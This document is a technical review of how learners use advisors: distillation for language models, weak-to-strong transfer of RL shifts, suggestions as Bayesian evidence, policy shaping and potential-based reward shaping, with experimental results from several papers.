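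The tests used seven sets of mathematics problems and a 4-billion-parameter advisor that averaged 46.4%. A 1.7-billion-parameter learner rose from 3.3% to 42.7% with plain distillation and to 46.2% with the reweighted version. A 4-billion-parameter learner reached 48.4% and 50.8% respectively, in one run each. Plain distillation accounted for most of the improvement for both learners, so copying the advisor helped far more than it hurt here.

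Only part of the additional gain seems to depend on the checked answers. On three of the test sets, plain distillation averaged 42.6% and the full method 45.8%. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the "right" and "wrong" labels among the solutions, the result was still 44.1%. That was a single run, but it suggests that about half of the gain came from other features of the reweighting, such as giving different weights to large and small disagreements.

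### When more guidance makes results worse

Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, give the advisor a more limited role. The checked answer determines the average score of a solution's tokens, and the advisor only decides how to divide the credit or blame among them. For each token, they take the difference d = q − p between the advisor's probability and the learner's, and subtract the average difference that the learner could expect from its own choices:

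A(a) = d(a) − Σ p(v) d(v).

Suppose the learner gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the advisor gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and their average under the learner's probabilities is −0.2. The scores are therefore −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The second token gets a positive score even though both models give it the same probability, because the learner would probably have chosen the first token instead, to which the advisor gives a lower probability than the learner does.

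These scores always lie between −0.5 and 2, and they approach zero when the learner is almost certain of its choice. In plain distillation, a token's score can fall without limit as the advisor's probability for it approaches zero. Chen and Pang found that about half of the guidance in plain distillation fell on the 4% of tokens to which the advisor gave a probability below 0.0001. Their own method put 59% of the guidance on the 12% of tokens that the learner was still unsure about, having chosen them with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5.

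They then tested whether more guidance would help. Normally the advisor scores only tokens that the learner has written. In this test, they also trained the learner on the advisor's top-ranked token, as though the learner had written it, whenever that token was neither the one the learner had written nor the learner's own top-ranked token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems and three training runs. The learner had 1.7 billion parameters. The advisor had 8 billion and scored 44.0%.

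| Training signal | Weight on advice | Without extra tokens | With extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor only | – | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| Checked answers only | 5 | 25.7 | 25.3 |
| Checked answers only | 10 | 25.7 | 24.8 |
| Checked answers only | 20 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| Checked answers and residual advantage | 5 | 28.8 | 26.8 |
| Checked answers and residual advantage | 10 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| Checked answers and residual advantage | 20 | 29.3 | 27.1 |

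The extra tokens helped slightly when the learner only imitated, and made results worse whenever it also learned from checked answers. In the last three rows, the learner still did better with the advisor than with checked answers alone. The learner did best when the advisor commented on the learner's choices without recommending others.

Chen and Pang suggest that the tokens the advisor favours may crowd out the learner's own exploration, but they note that the test changed several things at once and so can't identify the cause. The shortcut problem is another possible explanation. The checked answer gives some evidence of how well the learner can continue from a token it wrote, but no such evidence exists for tokens it never wrote.

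Another experiment by Chen and Pang distinguishes skill at solving problems from skill at advising. After each batch of solutions, they used the learner's attempts and the checked answers to adjust a small set of weights added to the advisor. The adjusted advisors solved 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than the original, but the learners they advised solved 1.0 to 1.5 points more than learners with the original advisor, in all four combinations of learner and training method. The advisor may have learned what kind of reasoning its learner could complete, although the checked answers also gave it information that the original advisor lacked.

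### How a weaker model can teach a stronger one

As mentioned earlier, a learner can surpass a weaker advisor by following the direction in which training changed the advisor. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, measure this change by comparing the weak model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning:

shift(a) = log(probability of a after training) − log(probability of a before training).

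Suppose training raised the weak model's probability of choosing a good method from 20% to 40% and lowered its probability of choosing a bad one from 80% to 60%. A stronger learner already chooses the good method 70% of the time. If it copied the trained weak model, that figure would fall to 40%. If it instead copies the change from training, it multiplies its probability of choosing the good method by 2 and the bad one by 0.75. This gives 1.4 and 0.225, or 86% and 14% after rescaling to add up to 100%.

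The shift also has a theoretical interpretation. Reinforcement learning for language models often maximises the reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength β. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(r/β).

If training reached the best policy, dividing the trained weak model's probability for an answer by its starting probability and taking the logarithm gives r/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given question. This log ratio therefore ranks the answers as the reward did. Together, the two versions of the weak model store the reward in a form that a stronger learner can use without anyone checking its answers.

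The learner writes the first 2,000 tokens of a solution, and the method uses the shift to score the learner's most likely tokens at each point. A penalty keeps the learner close to its starting policy. In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues transferred the shift from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to three learners. Reinforcement learning had raised that model's score on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, from 28.5% to 51.3%.

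| Learner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 |

Qwen3-1.7B gained the most, which took about four hours on eight graphics processors. It started slightly below the trained advisor and ended above it. The other two learners were better than the advisor from the start and still improved, so an advisor doesn't need to outperform the learner, even at the beginning of training.

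Feng and colleagues ran their main controls on R1-Distill-7B. Plain distillation from the same trained advisor lowered its score from 56.7% to about 50%, so the gain depended on transferring the shift instead of the policy. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps, transferred the shift to the larger model, and compared the result with training the larger model directly for the same number of steps. The transfer produced better results on AIME 2025, the following year's problems. The 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the small model, compared with 320 hours for the larger one. Feng and colleagues ran no such matched control for Qwen3-1.7B's 10-point gain, but they note that another project needed at least a week on 32 processors to reach a comparable score by training that model directly.

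The advisor must still have learned something useful. The shift after 300 steps of training was weaker than the shifts after 900 or more. The advisor must also be informative in the situations the learner reaches. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two competitions when it trained on the first 2,000 tokens of its solutions, but 45.6% when it trained on the first 6,000 for the same number of updates. Feng and colleagues think the later parts of its solutions were too unlike anything the weak models would have written for a reliable comparison between those models.

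The shift can also reflect the limits of the weak model's ability. If that model failed at a difficult method during training, it will have learned to avoid it, and the shift will make a learner less likely to use the method even if the learner could have completed it. In the shortcut example, an advisor that succeeds 60% of the time would learn to take the long way and would pass on this preference to a learner that succeeds 90% of the time. In Feng and colleagues' results, such losses did not outweigh the gains for these learners. Their method also requires the token probabilities of both versions of the weak model, which a black-box advisor does not provide.

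## Using suggestions as evidence without a model of the advisor

A black-box advisor provides only suggestions, but a suggestion can be useful even if the learner doesn't follow it. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, give the example of a pilot who is flying low and knows of another aircraft to the left when an air traffic controller suggests a left turn. The pilot doesn't have to obey, but can consider when a turn towards other traffic would make sense. One possibility is that there is high ground ahead, so the pilot has learned something about the world from the suggestion, regardless of how well the controller could fly the plane.

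### Beliefs about a hidden state

Many tasks are partially observable, which means that part of the state is hidden from the agent. An agent can deal with this by keeping a belief b, which gives a probability to every possible state. After each action a, it receives an observation o and updates its belief:

new b(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum over the previous states s gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The agent then rescales the results to add up to 1 and uses its policy to choose the next action based on the new belief.

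Asmar and Kochenderfer treat a suggestion as another observation. After the usual belief update, the agent multiplies the probability of each state s′ by the probability that the advisor would make this suggestion in s′. It can't know this second probability without knowing how the advisor chooses, so it uses its own policy as a guide. A state becomes more likely if the agent would have chosen the suggested action there itself.

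The scaled-rational version of this idea assumes that the advisor agrees with the agent's policy π with probability τ, and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. With n actions,

p(suggestion | s) = τ if the suggestion is π(s), and (1 − τ)/(n − 1) otherwise.

Suppose an agent is chasing an opponent it can't see. It has five actions, which are the four directions and "tag". It believes that the opponent is to the north with probability 0.7 and to the west with probability 0.3, so it plans to go north. The advisor suggests going west, and τ is 0.75. This suggestion has a probability of 0.75 if the opponent is to the west and 0.25/4 = 0.0625 if the opponent is to the north. The new probability of west is

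0.3 × 0.75 / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.0625) = 0.84.

The agent now goes west, as an obedient agent would. But an obedient agent would still believe the opponent was to the north, and would turn back as soon as the advice stopped.

An agent that was 95% sure of north would end up with a probability of 0.39 for west. It would keep going north, but a second suggestion to go west would raise the probability to 0.88 and change its mind. (This assumes that the opponent has stayed where it was and that the advisor's errors are independent of each other.)

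The noisy-rational version takes account of how bad a mistake would be:

p(suggestion a | s) ∝ exp(λ Q(s, a)),

where the Q values assume optimal play afterwards. If three actions have Q values of 5, 4 and 3, an advisor with λ = 0 suggests them equally often. With λ = 1 it suggests them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and with λ = 5 it nearly always suggests the best one. Some suggestions are therefore much stronger evidence than others. With λ = 1, the advisor is about 8,100 times less likely to suggest an action that costs 9 more than the best one. If a failed tag costs that much more than a move, a suggestion to tag is almost conclusive evidence that the opponent is within reach.

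### Fewer corrections

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested both versions on two standard problems, Tag and RockSample. In Tag, the chase just described, the agent loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for a successful tag and loses 10 for a failed one. The opponent moves away 80% of the time, and the agent sees it only when they are in the same square. In RockSample, a robot crosses a grid, collects rocks and leaves. It gains 10 points for leaving and 10 for each good rock, and loses 10 for each bad one. The robot knows where the rocks are, but it has to judge their quality with a sensor that is less accurate at a distance. One setup has eight rocks on a 7-by-7 grid and no penalty for using the sensor, while the other has four rocks on an 8-by-8 grid and a 1-point penalty for each reading.

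The advisor had access to the true state and used the agent's own policy. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the number of suggestions that differed from what the agent was about to do.

| Agent | Tag | RockSample, 7 by 7 | RockSample, 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −10.7 | 21.5 | 10.1 |
| Always obeys | −1.6 (3.7) | 28.5 (15.3) | 16.9 (8.4) |
| Obeys half the time | −6.8 (15.2) | 23.8 (15.1) | 12.7 (7.8) |
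| Scaled-rational, τ = 0.75 | −2.4 (3.3) | 27.3 (6.8) | 16.2 (2.8) |
| Scaled-rational, τ = 0.5 | −3.6 (3.9) | 27.0 (7.8) | 16.3 (3.2) |
| Noisy-rational, λ = 1 | −2.4 (3.6) | 26.8 (10.6) | 16.2 (5.2) |

Obeying every suggestion worked best when the advisor knew everything, but agents that used suggestions as evidence did nearly as well. They also needed fewer corrections, especially in RockSample. Once such an agent has inferred from a suggestion that a distant rock is good, it walks there by itself, whereas the obedient agent may need correcting at every step. Trusting the advisor less also hurt the evidence-based agents less. An agent that set τ to 0.5 kept most of the benefit, while one that obeyed only half the time lost much of it.

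Asmar and Kochenderfer then replaced some of the suggestions with random ones. Agents that used the suggestions as evidence still did better than an unaided agent when more than half were random. Suggestions can still be informative with this much randomness. If half are random, the advisor names the best of five actions 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A suggestion to go west is therefore six times as likely if west is right, and an agent that knew these figures would raise its probability that west is right from 0.3 to 0.72. A suggestion carries no information only when the advisor names the best action no more often than chance, which is 20% of the time here.

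### An advisor that plays worse than the agent

A later paper, *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), answers more directly whether an advisor has to beat the baseline. It simulated advisors that could see the true state but chose their suggestions by the noisy-rational formula. With λ = 1, the advisor plays badly. Because it made a suggestion at every step, an agent that always obeyed it earned exactly what the advisor would have earned alone.

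| Agent | Tag | RockSample, 7 by 7 | RockSample, 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −10.7 | 21.6 | 10.2 |
| Always obeys | −13.7 | 12.4 | 3.2 |
| Obeys half the time | −12.7 | 17.6 | 7.3 |
| Evidence, assuming λ = 1 (correct) | −8.0 | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Evidence, assuming λ = 5 (too trusting) | −9.7 | 15.0 | 10.0 |

An agent that knows the true state earns −2.3 on Tag. Relative to that score, the advisor's regret is 11.4 and the unaided agent's is 8.4, so ρ is about 1.4. In RockSample, ρ is above 2. Obeying the advisor half the time gave results roughly midway between always and never obeying, as expected from the averaging argument for followers. By that argument, the agent should ignore this advisor. But using the same suggestions as evidence cut the agent's regret on Tag by about a third.

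This works because the advisor knows where the opponent is but moves carelessly, while the agent moves well but doesn't know where to go. The agent updates its belief and then chooses its own action, so it uses what the advisor knows without copying the advisor's play.

In the last row, an agent that greatly overestimated the advisor's reliability did far worse than an unaided agent on the 7-by-7 grid. Asmar and Kochenderfer avoid most of this loss by having the agent estimate λ as it goes.

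An advisor can also perform as well as the agent and still not help it. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Asmar and Kochenderfer tested an advisor on the 8-by-8 grid that started with the same uncertainty about the rocks as the agent. Its suggestions never differed from the agent's plans, and the reward stayed at 10.1. On the same grid, the careless advisor that earned 3.2 alone had raised the agent's reward by 2.9. An advisor with partial knowledge, which initially gave each good rock a 75% chance of being good and each bad rock a 25% chance, raised the reward to 14.6 for an agent with τ = 0.99, compared with 13.7 for an agent that obeyed.

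### What the agent still has to know

The method assumes that the advisor and the agent have the same goal. Asmar and Kochenderfer designed it to withstand poor suggestions but not malicious ones. If the opponent were to the north and a hostile advisor suggested west, the agent in the example would assign 84% probability to the wrong direction.

This approach also assumes that a suggestion depends only on the true state. Real advisors base suggestions on their own beliefs, which may rest on evidence the agent has already used. If both have seen a faulty sensor reading that points west, the advisor's suggestion to go west adds no information, but the agent counts the reading twice. This problem may not have appeared in the experiments because the agents skipped the update whenever a suggestion matched their own plan. Asmar and Kochenderfer report that skipping these updates made a negligible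 difference in Tag and RockSample, but expect that it could matter elsewhere.

*Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024) treats a suggestion as evidence of what the advisor believes. The agent lists the beliefs the advisor could hold, given what the advisor might have observed, and discards those that would have led to a different suggestion. It then combines the remaining beliefs with its own. On several standard multiagent problems, this worked about as well as sharing every observation when the suggestions ruled out enough beliefs. But the method requires a model of the advisor, because the agent needs a copy or an approximation of the advisor's policy.

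The formulas don't have to describe the advisor accurately. In one test from the 2025 paper, the advisor was a simple rule that suggested north, west or east when the opponent was within two squares of the wall in that direction and the agent wasn't, and otherwise gave no advice. It never suggested tagging, so an agent that only followed its advice could not have won a game. Agents that could use a turn to ask for its advice still averaged between −7.4 and −9.1, compared with −10.8 for an unaided agent.

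The agent does without a model of the advisor only in a limited sense, because its own policy takes the place of one. In all these experiments, a planning algorithm had computed that policy in advance from a complete description of the environment. The agent already knew how to act in every state and was uncertain only about which state it was in.

A reinforcement learner starts without this knowledge. If all its Q values are zero, the noisy-rational formula gives every suggestion the same probability in every state, so a suggestion doesn't change the learner's belief. If its Q values are wrong, it will misread the suggestions. The method is therefore least useful early in training, when a learner needs the most help.

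### Evidence about the best action

A learner without a good policy can treat advice as evidence about which action is best. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) do this in *Policy Shaping*, where a person watches the learner and labels some of its actions "correct" or "wrong". The person means to give the right label, but the label the learner receives is accurate only with probability C, called the consistency of the feedback.

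Let Δ be the number of "correct" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for one action in one state. If the action was as likely as not to be optimal beforehand, the probability that it is optimal is now

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If labels are right 80% of the time (C = 0.8), one "correct" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right, and two give 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. With C = 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels there are, because the labels are no more informative than coin tosses. With C = 0.2, two "correct" labels give 0.06, so the action is probably wrong. Labels that are wrong 80% of the time are exactly as informative as labels that are right 80% of the time, as long as the learner uses the correct value of C.

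The accuracy at which advice carries no information is different for suggestions. An advisor that chooses at random among four moves is right 25% of the time, so one that is right half the time is already useful. Suggestions that are certain to be wrong are also less informative, because each rules out only one move in four. That provides log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits, compared with 2 bits for a suggestion that is certain to be right. The learner can recover the full 2 bits from wrong suggestions only if the errors follow a pattern, for example if the advisor always names the opposite direction.

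Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has one optimal action. The probability that it is action a is then proportional to

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

The learner multiplies this by the probability that a is optimal according to its own experience. It computes that probability with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each Q instead of a single estimate.

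For example, suppose the learner can go up or down, and estimates from its own experience that up has a 30% chance of being best. One "correct" label for up, with C = 0.8, changes the odds to 0.3 × 0.8 against 0.7 × 0.2, which raises the probability of up to 63%. If the learner had enough experience to put that chance at only 2%, the same label would raise it to just 8%. Advice therefore has less influence as the learner gains experience, without the schedule for phasing it out that a learner needs when it simply follows its advisor.

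Griffith and colleagues tested this on very small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program providing the labels. They compared it with reward shaping, which turns each label into extra reward or punishment. The table gives the gain in total reward over an unaided learner during 300 episodes, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward.

| Actions labelled | Labels accurate | Pac-Man, policy shaping | Pac-Man, reward shaping | Frogger, policy shaping | Frogger, reward shaping |
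|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 55% | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Labels with 55% accuracy didn't help, but they did almost no harm with policy shaping. The comparison with reward shaping is somewhat unequal, because policy shaping was given the true value of C, the probability that a label is correct, while reward shaping used the settings that worked best with perfect labels.

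In theory, with enough labels of 55% accuracy, the learner would identify the optimal action. But to be 95% sure about a single action in a single state, it would need 15 more "correct" labels than "incorrect" ones, which takes about 150 labels on average. With 80% accuracy, it takes about five.

Misestimating C did little harm in these games. When the true value was 0.8, a learner that assumed 0.55 largely ignored the labels and learned about as fast as an unaided learner, while one that assumed 1 learned faster than with the correct value. At C = 1 the learner follows the majority of the labels, which is usually right when there are many of them. Griffith and colleagues warn that the same assumption can lead to a poor policy when there are very few.

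A more serious weakness is that the formula treats errors as independent, while people and programs tend to repeat their mistakes. In the gridworld with the pits, an advisor that knows only the long route would always approve of moving up from the square above the start. After ten such labels, a learner with C = 0.8 would favour moving up over an unlabelled move by about a million to one, even though moving right is better. The advisor's average accuracy across the whole grid might well be 80%, but the learner can't work out from that average where the errors are. Later versions try to judge each piece of advice separately. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024), for example, gives a language model's advice less weight when the model's uncertainty is high.

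### Advice as an input

Policy shaping still requires the learner to know in advance what a label means. The learner can avoid this requirement by receiving the advice as an extra input alongside its observations and learning by trial and error how to respond. The advice then doesn't have to name an action, and could be a pair of coordinates, a sentence or a joystick movement.

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) is an early example. Its learner helps a person control a device without being told the person's goal. A neural network receives the observations and the person's commands, and learns from the task's reward alone which action to take. The commands are evidence about a hidden goal, much as suggestions are evidence about a hidden opponent in Tag. But this learner doesn't need a description of the environment, a list of possible goals or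 a model of how people give commands.

*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Every five steps, a language model receives a text map of a gridworld, the learner's recent actions and the task instruction, and suggests the next action. The learner's observation includes this hint and a signal that indicates whether a hint is available. The learner trains with PPO as usual, so it can follow or ignore the hints. In a sample of 30 hints, 73% were optimal.

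| Task | Success without hints | With language-model hints | With perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object in a described place | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

On the easiest task, the hints instead made learning faster. The learner reached 50% success after 120,000 steps, compared with 1.08 million without hints. The gain on the hardest task nearly disappeared when hints came every ten steps (18.9%), and it was smaller when the learner also received the written instruction (20.4%, compared with 15.9% without hints). In the main comparison, only the language model had the instruction, so the hints may have helped partly by revealing what the task was.

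A learner of this kind may still depend on its advisor after training. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, remove this dependence in two phases:

1. In the grounding phase, the learner practises simple tasks with a coach and earns reward for following the advice correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it what the advice means.
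2. In the improvement phase, the coach guides the learner through a new task. A second policy, which never sees the advice, learns to imitate what the learner did.

Watkins and colleagues don't model the coach, but somebody has to define the reward for following the simplest kind of advice, so the learner doesn't work out what that advice means entirely unaided. Only the simplest kind needs such a reward. Once the learner understands directions, for example, the coach can guide it with directions while also naming a point further along the route. The learner then imitates its own behaviour with only that point as input, and so learns to interpret that kind of advice too.

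The experiments used a gridworld, mazes for a simple moving point and mazes for a four-legged robot. Watkins and colleagues counted each piece of advice, demonstrated action and reward as one unit of supervision. In the point mazes, their method needed about one eighth as many units as learning from demonstrations and less than one twentieth as many as reinforcement learning, even counting the units used for grounding. That saving took only four new mazes to achieve, but the robot might need many more to make up for the units used in grounding. In two of the robot's mazes, reinforcement learning without advice eventually did better, reaching nearly perfect results after a million units, while the advised learner levelled off.

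Grounding often failed. One reason is that a learner that receives the advice "open the door" only when it is in front of a door can learn to open doors without learning what the words mean, because the advice, though accurate, adds nothing to what the learner can already observe. The form of the advice also matters. The learner interpreted "two squares up and one to the left" far more easily than the coordinates of the same point, although it could have computed one from the other.

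The learner was also vulnerable to errors in the advice. When Watkins and colleagues replaced a large share of the points with wrong neighbouring ones during the improvement phase, performance fell significantly. During grounding, the coach had made no mistakes and the learner had earned reward for following it, so the learner had no reason to learn when to ignore advice. Jain and Grossmann's learner, by contrast, trained with faulty hints and earned reward only for completing the task.

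### Language models that advise themselves

Researchers now train language models in a similar way. A model can often correct its answer after receiving a critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) treats the model with the critique as an advisor to the same model without it, so that the model learns to give the better answer at the first attempt. The source of the critique need not be able to solve the problem alone, as long as its comments help the model solve it. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) uses instructions instead of critiques. In one version, the model without instructions learns only from the instructed answers that were correct.

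The model can learn either from the answers it gives with advice or from corrections to the answers it gives without advice. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that corrections work substantially better, because they teach the model to avoid its own mistakes. Watkins and colleagues had similarly let the unadvised policy act first and had the coach comment afterwards, which worked at least as well as live coaching in the mazes but worse in the gridworld.

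A model may not make full use of the feedback it is shown. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest improvements when a model advised itself using the feedback that followed each of its actions. The paper proposes also training the model to predict this feedback, so that it learns how its environment responds.

### What a suggestion has to depend on

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an advisor names a door. The table compares three advisors, assuming the learner has learned how each behaves.

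| Advisor | Advisor's own success | Learner's success |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the right door | 100% | 100% |
| Always names the wrong door | 0% | 100% |
| Always says "left" | 50% | 50% |

A suggestion is useful when it depends on something the learner doesn't know, which here is the position of the prize. The advisor that never wins is therefore as useful as the one that always wins, and the one that wins half the time is useless.

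For a single decision, one can state this exactly. Let r(a) be the reward for action a and σ the suggestion. Without advice, the best the learner can expect is max E[r(a)], where the maximum runs over the actions. With advice, it can choose a different action for each suggestion, and expects

E[ max E[r(a) | σ] ] ≥ max E[r(a)].

The left side can't be smaller, because the learner could always ignore σ and choose as before. The two sides are equal if σ is independent of everything that affects the rewards, given what the learner already knows. They are also equal if σ changes the learner's beliefs but never changes which action is best. For example, the agent that was 95% sure of north still preferred north after a single suggestion to go west.

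The inequality holds however low the advisor's return is, but only if the learner interprets the suggestions correctly. On the 7-by-7 RockSample grid, the agent that mistook a careless advisor for a reliable one earned 6.6 less than it would have without advice.

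## Building advice into the reward or the policy

A learner that misreads its advisor can do worse than one with no advisor. To guard against this, a designer can build the advice into the reward or the policy so that bad advice slows learning but leaves the final policy unchanged. The obvious method, giving a bonus for every move the advisor would have made, lacks this protection because bad advice can change the final policy.

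### A bonus for every advised move

Suppose the learner in the gridworld earns a bonus of 1 whenever it makes the move that the long-route advisor would make. It earns the bonus on all seven moves of the long route, but only on the first and last moves of the short route. With the bonuses included, the long route returns 10.5 and the short route 8.2, so the learner will settle on the long route however much it explores.

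A bonus of 2 is worse. In the square above the exit, moving down as advised pays 10 + 2 = 12 and ends the episode. The learner could instead go left, up, right and down, which brings it back to the same square. The move to the left earns nothing, but the advisor would make each of the other three, so they pay 2 each. Circling forever returns

(0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + 0.9³ × 2) / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 14.2,

and the learner never leaves. The advisor itself would reach the exit from any of these squares.

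Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) reproduced the effect in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, using a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. A learner given a bonus for moving right or down got worse with training because it found a loop that earned more reward than reaching the goal.

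### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't make such loops worthwhile. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), which can be any guess at how promising the state is, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Progress towards promising states pays, and going back costs. Over an episode of T moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to

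[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If final states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the learner did. In a task that never ends, the leftover term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. The values with shaping, Q′, are therefore

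Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of those actions doesn't change. The optimal policy therefore stays the same even if the potentials are completely wrong.

The potential must be zero where an episode ends. If the pits in the gridworld had a potential of 20, falling into one on the first move would return −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8, while the short route would return 6.56, both before subtracting Φ for the start square. The learner would therefore prefer the pit.

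Suppose Φ is instead the long-route advisor's V, with zero for the exit and the pits. The shaped reward is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), which on this grid equals the advantage from the performance difference lemma. The long route therefore earns nothing, and the short route earns a reward only at the move where it improves on the advisor. In the circle next to the exit, the move to the left now has a reward of −3.44 and the other three moves have a reward of zero, so the agent no longer gains by circling.

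Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learner that starts at zero and receives potential-based shaping rewards behaves just like one that starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) and receives none, provided it keeps its estimates in a table and chooses actions by comparing them. Kadkol and Wong's learners, which started from the values of the states their advisor reached, got much the same help. Bad potentials therefore do the same harm as bad starting estimates, which experience eventually corrects.

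*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that these theorems guarantee safety but not how quickly the correction happens. One of its examples is a 2025 experiment in which Müller and Kudenko added a constant to the potentials of a learner with a neural network. In theory this should not change which policy is best, but it measurably changed how well the shaping worked. Wiewiora's result suggests a reason, since adding a constant is like raising or lowering all the starting estimates, and these affect how the learner explores.

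Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward is safe in every task, though other forms can be safe under further assumptions. Bahrpeyma describes a method that adds any bonus to the reward but subtracts all of it before the episode ends. Another method, ADOPS, published in 2025, adjusts the bonus so that actions that look worse under the real reward still look worse with the bonus added. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS kept the benefit of bonuses for exploring new situations, while earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. Those bonuses did not come from an advisor, and ADOPS relies on the learner's own value estimates, which are least reliable early in training.

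### Potentials for actions

A black-box advisor suggests actions and doesn't say how promising a state is. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, with the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the learner's next action. The sum telescopes as before, but what remains now depends on the action:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

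In the square above the start, moving right is worth 7.29 and moving up is worth 5.90. Suppose a good advisor recommends moving right, and the designer gives that move a potential of 2 and the others zero. After training, the estimates are 5.29 for right and 5.90 for up. A learner that picked the move with the larger estimate would go up, because the potential given to the recommended move lowered its estimate by 2.

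The learner therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, picking the one with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Before training, all its estimates are zero, so the sum is 2 for right and 0 for up, and the learner first tries moving right, as the advisor suggested. After training, the sums are the true values, 7.29 for right and 5.90 for up. If the advisor had recommended moving up, the learner would have tried that first but still learned to move right.

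With potential-based shaping, the final policy can be optimal even if the advice is bad. But potentials can be an awkward way to express advice. If the designer gives an action a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states and the learner takes it in both, then without discounting the extra reward for the first move is 1 − 1 = 0, so the shaping doesn't encourage that move.

### Converting any advice into potentials

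Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the designer to be able to write down any advice reward R⁺(s, a), such as 1 for moving right or down, and have the learner work out potentials to match. Their learner trains a second table of values on the negative of the advice reward:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [−R⁺(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)],

where β is a learning rate. Once the table has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −R⁺(s, a) plus the average of γΦ(s′, a′). Rearranged, this means that the extra reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R⁺(s, a) on average, as intended.

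On the 20-by-20 grid, the method learned much faster than an unaided learner, using the same advice that had trapped the learner given the plain bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested it on balancing a pole on a cart, where the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps the pole stayed up over 100 episodes, each capped at 10,000 steps.

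| Method | Best discount factor for each | Same discount factor (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3,122 | 3,122 |
| Plain bonus | 6,821 | 3,405 |
| Fixed potentials for actions | 3,963 | 66 |
| Fixed potentials based on the pole's angle | 8,292 | 2,118 |
| Learned potentials | 9,181 | 5,228 |

The plain bonus did no obvious harm here, because the task requires a loop that keeps the episode going. The fixed potentials come with a guarantee about the optimal policy, but that guarantee does not ensure fast learning. With a discount factor of 0.8, a learner given sensible advice as fixed potentials for actions achieved about 2% of the unaided learner's result.

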